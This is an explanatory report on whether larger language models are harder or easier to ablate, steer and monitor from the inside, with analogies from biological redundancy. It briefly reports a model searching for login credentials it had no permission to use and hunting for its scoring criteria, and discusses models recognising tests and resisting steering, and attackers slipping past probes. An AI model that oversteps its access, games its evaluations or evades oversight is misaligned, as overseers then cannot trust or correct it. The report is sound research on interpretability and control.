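# Does scale make a language model's internals easier or harder to control and oversee?

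## How researchers change a language model from the inside

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every text. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. A model's size, or scale, usually means its number of parameters. Models from different families also differ in design and training data, so the effect of scale is easiest to isolate by comparing models within a single family.

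Users normally change a model's behaviour through the prompt, and developers change it by further training, which alters the weights. Researchers can also intervene partway through a run by overwriting some of the activations or adding something to them. The remaining layers then continue from the altered values. Some researchers do this to control the output, and others do it to work out which parts of the network are responsible for what. A related practice, useful for oversight, is to read the activations without changing them.

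### From a sentence to a score

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification, or IOI. It is still a common test case, partly because it is easy to score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out that the right answer is a single token and that researchers can vary the names, places and objects in a controlled way.

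A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token. Exponentiating the logits gives the tokens' relative probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. For IOI, the natural measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

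GPT-2 small reaches these scores in 12 layers. Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a representation of the token itself. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the running total the residual stream and described it as a communication channel, since the layers have no other way to pass information along. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

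Each layer has a set of attention heads (12 in GPT-2 small) and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The heads work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. The MLP layer is a set of neurons that processes each position separately. A component is anything that adds its own output to the residual stream, whether a head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron within an MLP layer.

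According to Wang and colleagues, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice in the Mary and John sentence, and others then steer attention away from "John". A third group in the late layers, the name mover heads, attends from the end of the sentence back to "Mary" and copies that name into the residual stream at the final position. The model then rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to produce logits.

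Because the final vector is a sum, the logit is very nearly a sum too. Write C₁, C₂ and so on for the outputs of the components at the last position, and w for the direction that the fixed matrix assigns to "Mary". If we treat the rescaling as constant, then

logit of "Mary" = w·C₁ + w·C₂ + w·C₃ + … + a constant

Each term w·Cᵢ is the direct effect of component i, the amount by which it raises or lowers the answer, not counting its influence through later components. A name mover head has a large direct effect. The answer also depends on a head that detects the repeated "John", but that head has almost no direct effect because its influence passes through other heads.

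### Taking a part out

To find out what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its output during a run and seeing how the logits change. There are three common replacements.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they removed it. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference texts, and resample ablation substitutes its output on one other text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these two methods delete only the information that varies across the reference texts. For example, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removed the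 information that the name was "Mary" but kept the information that the next word should be a name.

The choice of reference sentence determines what an activation patching experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the indirect object identification (IOI) task. If the reference sentence has the same two names in the same order as the original but Mary hands over the drink, patching its activations into the original run identifies components that track who the recipient is. If the reference sentence is about Alice, Bob and Charlie, the same procedure identifies everything relevant to the task. Patching in this direction shows whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching activations from the original into the reference run shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. A component can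 easily be one without the other.

None of the three replacements is neutral. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean ablation as different doses of the same intervention, some of which push the component well outside the range of values it takes on ordinary text.

### Measuring what the rest of the network does in response

An ablation changes the logit in two ways. It removes the component's own contribution, and it changes the input to every later component, which may change their outputs. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe this using terms from causal inference. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the logit when the consequences can spread through the whole network. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its value from the intact run. These effects are hard to separate in medicine or economics, but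 researchers can separate them in a neural network because they can hold any component at any value and rerun the computation as often as they like.

One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a part should break things further down the line. Often it is smaller, because later components change their outputs in a way that offsets the loss. This is self-repair, which researchers first noticed on IOI sentences. It happens within a single run, with no retraining. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as a subtraction:

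self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. They use resample ablation, and because the replacement comes from an unrelated text, the head's new direct effect is close to zero, a change of about −0.5. If the rest of the network did not respond, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the network has made up three fifths of the loss.

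The result can also be negative. Had the logit fallen by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda class that case as breakage, meaning that later components needed the head's output and do worse without it. (For a head that lowers the correct token's logit in the first place, the signs flip.)

Rushing and Nanda acknowledge a limitation of the formula, which measures how far a network makes up for a lost direct effect. The heads that register the repeated "John" have hardly any direct effect to lose, so the formula gives little evidence of whether anything replaces them.

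### Putting a direction in

Steering adds something to the residual stream instead of taking something out. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model once on the prompt "Love" and once on the prompt "Hate", recorded the residual stream at the same layer in both runs, and subtracted one from the other. The difference is a steering vector. They then gave the model a new prompt and, at that layer, computed

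new activation = old activation + c × (activation on "Love" − activation on "Hate")

where c sets the strength of the push. The weights stay as they were. After the words "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, brought wedding talk into more than 90% of completions, against about 2% without it.

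Later methods mostly use many pairs of prompts instead of one. Contrastive activation addition, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists among the most common methods, averages the difference in activations over all the pairs and adds the result at every token position. The choice of layer also matters. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment on a large model in which the vector was added at layer 40, about halfway through the network, so that it could affect the remaining layers.

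The layers after a steering vector is added could also weaken or cancel its effect. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that this effect depends on the model's state when the vector is added and on the computation that follows. Later layers can compensate for a missing contribution, which is known as self-repair. They might offset an added one too, though self-repair doesn't prove that they do.

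*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under realistic assumptions about how a model starts its training, that almost surely no prompt would produce exactly the same activation as steering does. The steered activation can still be very close to one that a prompt would produce. Even so, Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation also puts models in states their training never prepared them for, so their responses may be erratic.

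Anthropic has briefly used steering in a commercial product. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system card (the safety report published with a model) listed steering vectors among the methods for making the model less effective on requests about building highly capable AI. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that users received no notice of this. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic changed its approach within 48 hours of a hostile reaction, and such requests now trigger a visible switch to another model.

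### Reading without writing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property of the text or the model's state. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activation at a middle layer by learned weights, then averages the results over the tokens to get a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene.

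Probes are attractive because the model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a second language model that they consulted only when the probe's score fell in the uncertain middle range. The pair made fewer errors than the second model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the price. Google now runs probes of this kind in versions of Gemini that the public uses. However, probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones, and determined attackers still got through.

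Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of what it is meant to find. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large set. These directions are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic used features to monitor the model's training. Software flagged transcripts in which a feature of concern was unusually active. In one transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on.

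### Control, oversight and explanation

Researchers can use the same direction to read a model's activations and to change them. Projecting an activation onto the direction gives a classifier, and adding or subtracting the direction steers the model. But a direction that works for one purpose may not work as expected for the other. The Mythos Preview system card describes a session in which the model searched for login credentials it had no permission to use, while features for security risks and for unsafe, risky code were active. The unsafe-code feature was a useful warning sign, but when Anthropic amplified it moderately, the model searched less because it refused the task more often. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model then tried ordinary methods. Anthropic interprets the feature as carrying a negative connotation along with its content.

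Steering works even though no one has a clear account of how, as Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) note in *What Drives Representation Steering?* For vectors that make a model refuse requests, they found that freezing every head's attention pattern reduced the effect by only 8.83%. The vectors seem to act mainly on what the heads copy, and much less on where they attend.

Researchers usually explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries it out. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit contains 26 heads, and it keeps 87% of the logit difference when they mean-ablate all the other heads. This doesn't rule out other circuits that would pass the same test, and Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, caution against treating one discovered circuit as the unique mechanism. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures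 in MambaVision* (2026) collects related warnings from earlier work, including that the layer where a fact appears to be stored is a poor guide to the best layer for editing it, and that an intervention can change behaviour through a pathway that is dormant in normal runs.

Most of the detailed work on IOI used GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, so three questions remain about larger models. One is whether compensation grows with size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested the Mary and John sentence on six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Removing ten heads from each model would damage some more than others, so they compared the models at an equal loss of direct contribution and measured how much of that loss reached the output.

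Steering might also weaken as models get larger. A larger model usually has more layers after the point of intervention, and those layers could either pass the change along or cancel it.

The last question is whether ablation still shows what causes what. Suppose an attention head has a large direct effect, but removing it changes nothing because the rest of the network fully compensates. Rushing and Nanda ask whether such a head is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, which the ablation result alone can't determine.

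## Three answers to whether size makes this harder

Some researchers expect larger models to be harder to change from the inside, some expect them to be easier, and others think size matters less than the concept, layer and method a researcher chooses. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) names two rival hypotheses. "Control Collapse" is the idea that interventions which used to suppress a misbehaviour become brittle or stop working as models grow more capable. The "Compatibility Claim" is that a system could be far more capable than people and still be easy to steer. Hoscilowicz treats which one is right as an open empirical question, and counts prompting and further training as steering.

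### Larger models are harder to steer

The online post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* warns people who work on steering to plan now for its failure. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, offer an explanation that fits the same argument. Put together, the case is:

1. Steering works only within a range of strengths. If the push is too weak, the model recovers, and if it is too strong, the model loses capability.
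2. Larger models have more layers after the point of intervention and more parts that can do the same job, so it takes a stronger push to change what they do.
3. More capable models understand their own output better, so they correct steered text more often.
4. The strength at which a model becomes incoherent doesn't rise fast enough to make up for this.
5. The workable range therefore narrows as models grow, until no strength works.

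Let c_min be the smallest steering strength c that changes the behaviour and c_max the largest that leaves the output coherent. Steering is possible only if

c_min < c_max

The post calls the region between c_min and c_max the "viable steering window". A larger model might need a larger c just because its activations are larger. This is not a problem if c_max rises in proportion, because the window closes only if c_min grows faster than c_max. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) provides good evidence that such a window exists. It found that success rises and then falls as strength increases, in every model and with every method it tested.

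Ali and colleagues suspect that c_min rises with size because larger models "drown out" the vector with the extra computation they do after it. Two mechanisms would fit this description. Later layers might dilute the vector by adding so much output of their own that it makes up a smaller share of the residual stream, which could happen even if they didn't respond to the vector. Or they might cancel it by adding something that points in the opposite direction. A researcher can overcome dilution by raising c, at least until the model's text becomes incoherent. Cancellation is harder to overcome because later layers may counteract a stronger vector more strongly.

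In the discussion below the post, its author suggests another reason, which applies when researchers steer a model towards a false answer. Larger models may recall facts through stronger, more redundant circuits that span more layers, which a single vector can't easily override.

The post's author supports the idea that capable models correct themselves by comparing steering to mental illness. Weak steering is like an intrusive thought, which people usually don't act on, while strong steering is like obsessive-compulsive disorder or a delusion, which makes a person less effective. One commenter saw no reason why steering should resemble either condition. But the idea doesn't depend on the comparison. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that models sometimes return to their task partway through an answer while the steering is still active, and that the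 largest model tested did so most often. A model also doesn't need a motive to resist. The post's author thinks a steered model may be unaware of the mechanisms that restore its answer.

The least supported premise is that c_max fails to keep up. The post gives no mechanism for this, only a small test on Google's Gemma 3 models in which the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Commenters proposed other explanations for that result:

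- Ordinary text produces only some of the activations that are mathematically possible. In a larger model this set may have a more complicated shape, so that a push in a straight line leaves it sooner. A better-designed vector might stay inside.
- Google may have trained Gemma in a way that blocks simple steering. The author thinks this is unlikely to be deliberate, because Gemma is meant for research.
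- A specific false fact may be an unusually difficult target. The author puts most weight on this explanation for why steering was so hard overall, but it doesn't explain why the larger models were harder to steer than the smaller ones.

The "soon" in the post's title is based on a comparison with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. Researchers would like to suppress this ability with steering, so that a model behaves in tests as it would in real use. According to the post, the first real signs of it came with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. By September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of the tests that the evaluator Apollo ran on it. The post suggests that resistance to steering could develop at a similar rate. This is weak evidence, because how fast one ability appeared is a poor guide to how fast another will. Anthropic was still using steering vectors in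 Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so it presumably expected them to have some effect on a frontier model.

The commenter who rejected the comparison with mental illness attributes resistance to steering to self-repair. If that is right, ablation has the same problem. A model with more spare parts would change less when researchers removed one, so they would learn less about what that part did. The post and Ali and colleagues discuss only steering, but this conclusion follows from their premise about spare parts.

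### Larger models are easier to read and steer

The opposing case starts from what larger models represent:

1. Probes and steering vectors both work best when a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations.
2. As models grow, they represent more general concepts in this way and depend less on surface features of the text.
3. A steering vector changes the output when it lines up with the directions the model uses to score tokens, and more concepts line up in larger models.
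4. Larger models therefore give researchers more to read and more to push on.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how Llama 2 models represent true and false statements. They concluded that small models represent surface characteristics, while large ones represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for statements of the form "x is larger than y" was roughly the reverse of the direction for "x is smaller than y", so a probe trained on one kind would tend to get the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds shared a direction.

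Larger models may also represent concepts that matter for safety, such as deception, more clearly and fully. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) gives this as the likely reason its lie detectors were more accurate on larger models. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that models become steerable during training as their concepts become easier to separate with a straight boundary. This supports a link between clearer representations and steering, but the study covered only models of about 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that greater size produces clearer representations.

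A clean representation makes a concept easier to read, but it doesn't guarantee that pushing on it will change the output. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, supplies the missing step. Suppose a researcher adds c × d to the residual stream, where d is the steering direction. If later layers pass it along unchanged, and we again treat the final rescaling as constant, the logit of a token rises by about

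c × (w·d)

where w is the direction that the output matrix assigns to the token. A vector that separates two concepts perfectly will do nothing for the target token if w·d is close to zero. Billa estimated alignment by applying the output matrix to activations partway through the network and checking whether the right token came out on top. Among Pythia models, alignment increased with size, though it levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

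The formula leaves out how later layers respond, which is what people who expect steering to fail worry about. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa could steer factual concepts only at late layers, where little of the network remained to respond. Good alignment at those layers doesn't show that a vector would still work if many more layers followed.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) states this view most directly. It concludes from tests on hundreds of concepts that "newer, larger models are more steerable", and it uses the same representations to detect hallucinations and toxic content. Newer models differ from older ones in training as well as size, so the improvement could come from training, size or both. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers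 Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026).

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argue that because a network can still work after losing whole layers, it can't be explained purely by circuits, and researchers should study its representations instead. They borrow a distinction from neuroscience between explaining cognition through connections among individual neurons and explaining it through patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Their argument is a good answer to the problem of compensation for probes, which change nothing that a network could compensate for. It is less convincing for steering, because later layers can respond to an added direction just as they respond to a missing component.

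### Size matters less than concept, layer, method and training

Some researchers doubt that size explains much in either direction:

1. Steering succeeds or fails for many reasons unrelated to size, including the concept, the wording of the input, the layer and the model's training.
2. Concepts that are hard to steer in one model tend to be hard to steer in another.
3. When a method fails on a larger model, the fault may lie with the method, and researchers can improve it.
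4. A model's size therefore says little about whether someone can steer it towards a particular behaviour.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, compared two chat models from different families, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 14 billion. Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in both. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, meaning the set of questions that defines a behaviour. Even within one dataset, the same vector could push some answers in the intended direction and others in the opposite one.

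In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models, up to 36 of them, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They looked for architectural features that explained why steering worked in some models and failed in others, including the number of layers and attention heads, which usually increase with size. They found no discernible pattern. Training after pretraining improved one steering method on average and made another worse.

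Billa's work also supports this view, because it explains how one model can be both easy and hard to steer. If a concept isn't yet present at a layer, no method can steer it there. If it is present but doesn't line up with the output, simple vectors fail, but a more sophisticated method might work. If it does line up, a simple vector is enough. Which case applies depends on the concept and the layer, so a researcher who tests only one concept at the middle layer could easily mistake a poor choice of layer for an effect of size.

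Several replies to *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggest that steering methods could become more sophisticated as models do. One commenter compared the post's technique to 14th-century surgery and asked for a reason why this couldn't happen. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) offers some support. It reports that vectors trained with its new method "scale with model size" in models of up to 27 billion parameters, though the method's advantage over others shrank in the larger models. The post's author welcomed better methods but replied that safety would then depend on people finding a new method for each generation of models and putting in the effort to use it, which is worse than having a method that keeps working. This seems right, so size could still matter a great deal in practice even if some method always works.

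The larger weakness of this view is that wide variation doesn't rule out a trend. Steering could become a little harder with each increase in size, even if the difficulty varies much more from concept to concept. Comparing Tan and colleagues' two models can't isolate the effect of size, since they also differ in design and training data. Da Silva and colleagues found one possible effect of size. Task vectors, which replace an activation with one recorded from a prompt containing worked examples, were more reliable in the seven models they tried with 13 billion parameters or more than in the smaller ones.

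### What each answer predicts

Each of these views can be partly right. A larger model could represent a concept more cleanly and also be better at restoring it after someone interferes, so probes would improve while steering became harder. Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models, although harder to steer, might allow more precise steering if researchers match each feature to its best layer.

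A fair test of steering would compare models from one family on the same concepts, using the best layer and strength for each model, and would measure both success and coherence. It would also try more than one method, because with only one, a narrower range of usable strengths in larger models could be due to either the models or the method.

Proponents have made some of the predictions below themselves, and the rest follow from their premises.

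| Factual question | Larger is harder | Larger is easier | Size is secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a removed component's direct effect does the network make up? | A larger share in larger models | No clear prediction, since directions could stay useful either way | It depends more on the component and task than on size |
| What happens to the range of workable steering strengths? | It narrows and eventually closes | It stays open or widens, and more concepts become steerable | It varies with concept and layer, and better methods widen it |
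| How often do models notice and undo steering? | More often as they become more capable | Too rarely to outweigh the benefit of cleaner representations | It depends mainly on training, the prompt and the kind of steering |
| How well does ablation show what a component does? | Less well in larger models | Poorly for single components, but better for whole representations | It depends mainly on the task and the replacement activation |
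| Do probes become more accurate? | No clear prediction, since probes don't change the model | Yes, and they transfer better to new kinds of text | It depends mainly on the concept, layer and training examples |

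## What biology shows about systems that survive damage

The argument that larger models are harder to change depends on the claim that they have more parts that can do the same job. Biologists have studied backup parts for much longer than computer scientists. They delete genes, block ion channels and trace the effects of brain injuries, and often find that the organism copes surprisingly well. Some of these experiments closely resemble ablation, though living things also have ways of recovering that a language model lacks.

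### Identical spares and overlapping parts

A redundant system has several identical parts that do the same job, like an aircraft with two copies of the same pump. In a degenerate system, structurally different parts can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023), physicists were the first to use the term "degenerate", for distinct states of an atom with the same energy. The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally collected examples from across biology in a 2001 review, and much of the later work builds on it.

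The classic example is the genetic code. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and several triplets can specify the same amino acid. GGU and GGC, for example, both specify glycine. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, gives another example from metabolism. Cells can break down glucose by two routes, and either can substitute for the other, although their overall effects on the cell differ. In the brain, many different groups of neurons can drive the same movement. If an injury destroys one pathway, another can sometimes take over, even one that normally does something else.

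The difference between redundancy and degeneracy affects what a researcher learns from removing a part. Removing a part that has an identical copy may have no effect in any test, while a degenerate part can look dispensable in one test and be essential in another.

### Measuring the overlap

In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed a formula for each property. Both formulas use mutual information, which is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022) explain in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* that mutual information doesn't show which of the two is the cause. To get around this, researchers inject random noise into some of the parts and measure how much of it shows up in the output.

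Let X be a system of n parts and O its output. Then

redundancy = (sum of MI between each single part and O) − MI(X; O)

degeneracy = sum over k from 1 to n of [average MI between k parts and O − (k/n) × MI(X; O)]

Redundancy is high when the parts have a lot of influence individually but little more when combined. Degeneracy adds up how far groups of every size exceed their proportional share of the information in the output. If every part had a separate job of equal importance, half of the parts would account for half of that information.

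Suppose a system has three parts with two switches each, and its output is a row of lights. Some lights have more than one switch, like the light on a staircase, and flipping any of those switches changes the light. Noise flips each switch in some chosen parts with probability one half, while the switches in the other parts stay still. The table compares three ways of wiring the system.

| Wiring | MI for 1 part | MI for 2 parts | MI for all 3 | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
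|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each part controls two lights of its own | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All three parts control the same two lights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Each pair of parts shares one light | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In the last row, redundancy is 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3, and degeneracy is (2 − 1) + (3 − 2) + (3 − 3) = 2. The identical parts and the overlapping parts have the same degeneracy score, so this score alone doesn't show whether parts are copies of each other. The overlapping parts have less redundancy and control three lights instead of two.

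These formulas are impractical for large systems because they require an average over every possible group of parts. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) point out in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* that a system of 100 parts has more than 10³⁰ groups. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Albert and colleagues add that the redundancy formula gives only a total and doesn't identify the redundant parts.

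The degeneracy score can also mislead. When Kocaoglu and Alexander cut connections in simulated networks of ten genes, the score went up. They suspect this happened because a disconnected gene never changes, and the formula can't distinguish a steady output from a dead one. After they added occasional random changes to every gene, the score fell as they cut more connections, as expected.

### How spare capacity can travel along a chain

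*Networked buffering* (Whitacre and Bender, 2010) describes how parts with overlapping functions protect a system in a way that identical spares can't. In a restaurant, for example, one worker might be able to cook or serve, and another to serve or clean. If there is less cooking and more cleaning to do one evening, the first can switch to serving, which frees the second to clean. Spare capacity in the kitchen has then helped with the cleaning, even though nobody can both cook and clean.

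Longer chains work the same way, and a system with many partial overlaps has a huge number of these chains. If the restaurant instead had pairs of workers with identical skills, each pair could help only with its own two jobs. The total skills could be the same in both restaurants, so the difference comes from how the skills overlap.

Whitacre and Bender tested this in a simulation of genes and proteins. Each protein could bind to two kinds of target, and the system had to keep all the targets occupied after losing some genes. Systems with partly overlapping proteins survived more combinations of gene loss than systems with identical ones, and their advantage grew with the size of the system. The advantage disappeared when a protein could change its behaviour only if it shared a function with a lost one, which ruled out chains of such changes. They concluded that roughly half of the robustness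 in the overlapping systems came from proteins with no direct connection to the damage.

Most individual changes were small, so they would be hard to detect in a real organism. If compensation in a language model were similar, researchers who looked only for one obvious replacement would miss much of it.

In the simulation, larger overlapping systems had a bigger advantage over redundant ones, but the share of robustness that came from indirect responses hardly changed with size. The simulated proteins could switch targets freely, so the simulation shows that chains can work, but not how common they are in nature.

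### Lobster rhythms

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a small circuit that controls stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Its neurons fire bursts in a fixed, repeating order. Prinz and colleagues reduced the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from no connection to one strong enough to control the receiving cell. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

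About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features fell within the lobsters' range. These circuits included every possible combination of the model neurons. Across them, six of the seven synapses took every strength the researchers had tried, while the seventh was almost always weak.

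This result shows that many different circuits can produce the same rhythm, but any one of them might still fail if it lost a part. Bernard suggests that a circuit that lost one type of ion channel could shift to another configuration and keep its rhythm. This would require a process that adjusts the remaining channels and synapses, and the simulated circuits had no such process.

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested damage more directly. The researchers built 100 model circuits with similar rhythms, changed their settings at random, and counted how often the rhythm survived. In all 100, changes to the neurons' own ion channels did more harm than changes to synapses. But some circuits were more resilient than others, so similar behaviour in normal conditions was a poor guide to how a circuit would respond to damage.

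Bernard argues that, because of such differences, a drug that blocks one channel might disrupt the rhythm in one animal and do nothing in another. Researchers who averaged the results would report a moderate effect that occurred in neither animal.

### Yeast with missing genes

Experiments on yeast are a closer parallel to ablation. Researchers have created thousands of strains that each lack a single gene, and many of them grow normally. One possible reason is that the missing gene has a duplicate elsewhere in the genome, left by an ancient copying error.

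If duplicate genes can compensate for each other, deleting a gene should do less harm when a duplicate remains. Gu and colleagues checked this for nearly all single-gene deletions in yeast, and Weitzman (2003) reported that deletions of duplicated genes were less often lethal. Gu and colleagues estimated that duplicates explain at least a quarter of the deletions with no visible effect.

Much of the rest could be due to degeneracy, since yeast often has more than one pathway to the same product. Whitacre and Bender cite an estimate that more than half of genetic robustness comes from such distributed effects. But some of the genes may not have been needed under the conditions tested. *Role of Duplicate Genes in Robustness against Deleterious Human Mutations* (Hsiao and Vitkup, 2008) notes that a gene that seems unnecessary in the laboratory may be essential under other growth conditions.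 Similarly, if researchers ablate part of a language model and test it on only one task, the part may seem unnecessary even though other tasks depend on it.

Yeast can also recover over many generations. In *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution*, researchers let strains with missing genes evolve in the laboratory and found evidence of compensation for 128 of the missing genes. Even with a generous definition of a duplicate, only 25% of these genes had one, and genes with duplicates were no more likely to be compensated than genes without. There was only one clear case of a strain recovering by making extra copies of the missing gene's duplicate. The genes that provide backup before damage can therefore be quite different from the genes involved in adapting to it afterward.

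### Zebrafish that compensate for one kind of damage

Compensation can also depend on how researchers remove a gene's function. A knockout changes the gene itself, while a knockdown interferes with its messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi and colleagues (2015) compared the two methods on egfl7, a zebrafish gene involved in blood vessel growth. Knockdowns caused severe defects, but most knockout fish looked normal.

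To test whether the knockdown molecule had harmful side effects, Rossi and colleagues injected it into knockout fish, which had no working egfl7 for it to block. These fish were much less sensitive to the molecule than other fish, though side effects should have harmed both equally. The researchers then found that a group of related genes was more active in the knockout fish but not in the knockdown fish, which suggests that these genes were compensating for the loss of egfl7.

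*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy et al., 2019) later identified a trigger for this compensation. It found that cells break down faulty messenger RNA from a mutated gene, and that this breakdown increases the activity of genes with similar sequences. Mutants that made no messenger RNA from the gene didn't show this response and had worse defects.

So the response depended on what the damage left behind, as well as on which function was missing. Later layers of a language model may likewise respond differently to zero, mean and resample ablation.

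### Do larger or more complex organisms compensate more?

The evidence is mixed on whether duplicate genes protect mammals at least as well as they protect yeast, as they should if complexity reliably brought more backup. In yeast and nematode worms, losing a duplicated gene usually does less harm than losing a gene with no duplicate. *Effect of Duplicate Genes on Mouse Genetic Robustness* describes two studies of knockout mice that found duplicated genes were about as likely to be essential as genes with no duplicate. But Hsiao and Vitkup concluded that duplicates play an important part in protecting humans from harmful mutations.

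One proposed explanation for the mouse results is that the two groups of genes weren't comparable. Duplicated mouse genes tend to make proteins that interact with a larger number of other proteins, so losing one of these genes might do more damage if it had no backup. A duplicate could then provide protection that doesn't show up in the results, because the gene it backs up is more important.

The evidence from simulations is more positive. Whitacre cites work in which more complex artificial neural networks also had higher degeneracy scores. But this correlation is less informative than it sounds, because the measure of complexity was high when parts were both specialised and well integrated, which is close to what degeneracy means.

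Ecology suggests that the flexibility of a system's parts might matter more than their number. Theorists long expected ecosystems with more species to be less stable, while field evidence suggested the opposite. Whitacre and Bender describe a model by the ecologist Michio Kondoh that resolves the conflict. In the model, adding species makes an ecosystem more stable if the species can switch between many potential foods. If language models are similar, extra components would help a model compensate for damage only where they overlap in function and can respond to a loss.

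None of this shows that bigger systems generally compensate more for damage. Yeast, worms, mice and humans differ in much more than size, so comparing them, like comparing language models from different families, doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

Natural selection acts on organisms that suffer mutations and injuries, so it can favour those that survive them. Ordinary training, by contrast, adjusts an intact language model to predict text. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, is a partial exception. However, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair even in models trained without dropout, so a network can acquire it without being damaged during training.

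Selection also often fails to preserve spare genes. *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* explains that exact duplicates are unstable. While one copy does the job, mutations can disable the other without harming the organism, and most duplicates are lost this way. Those that last have usually divided up the original job or taken on a new one. Whitacre and Bender think that much of the degeneracy in nature arose passively, without selection for robustness. If they are right, the absence of such selection in training is a weaker objection to the analogy than it first appears.

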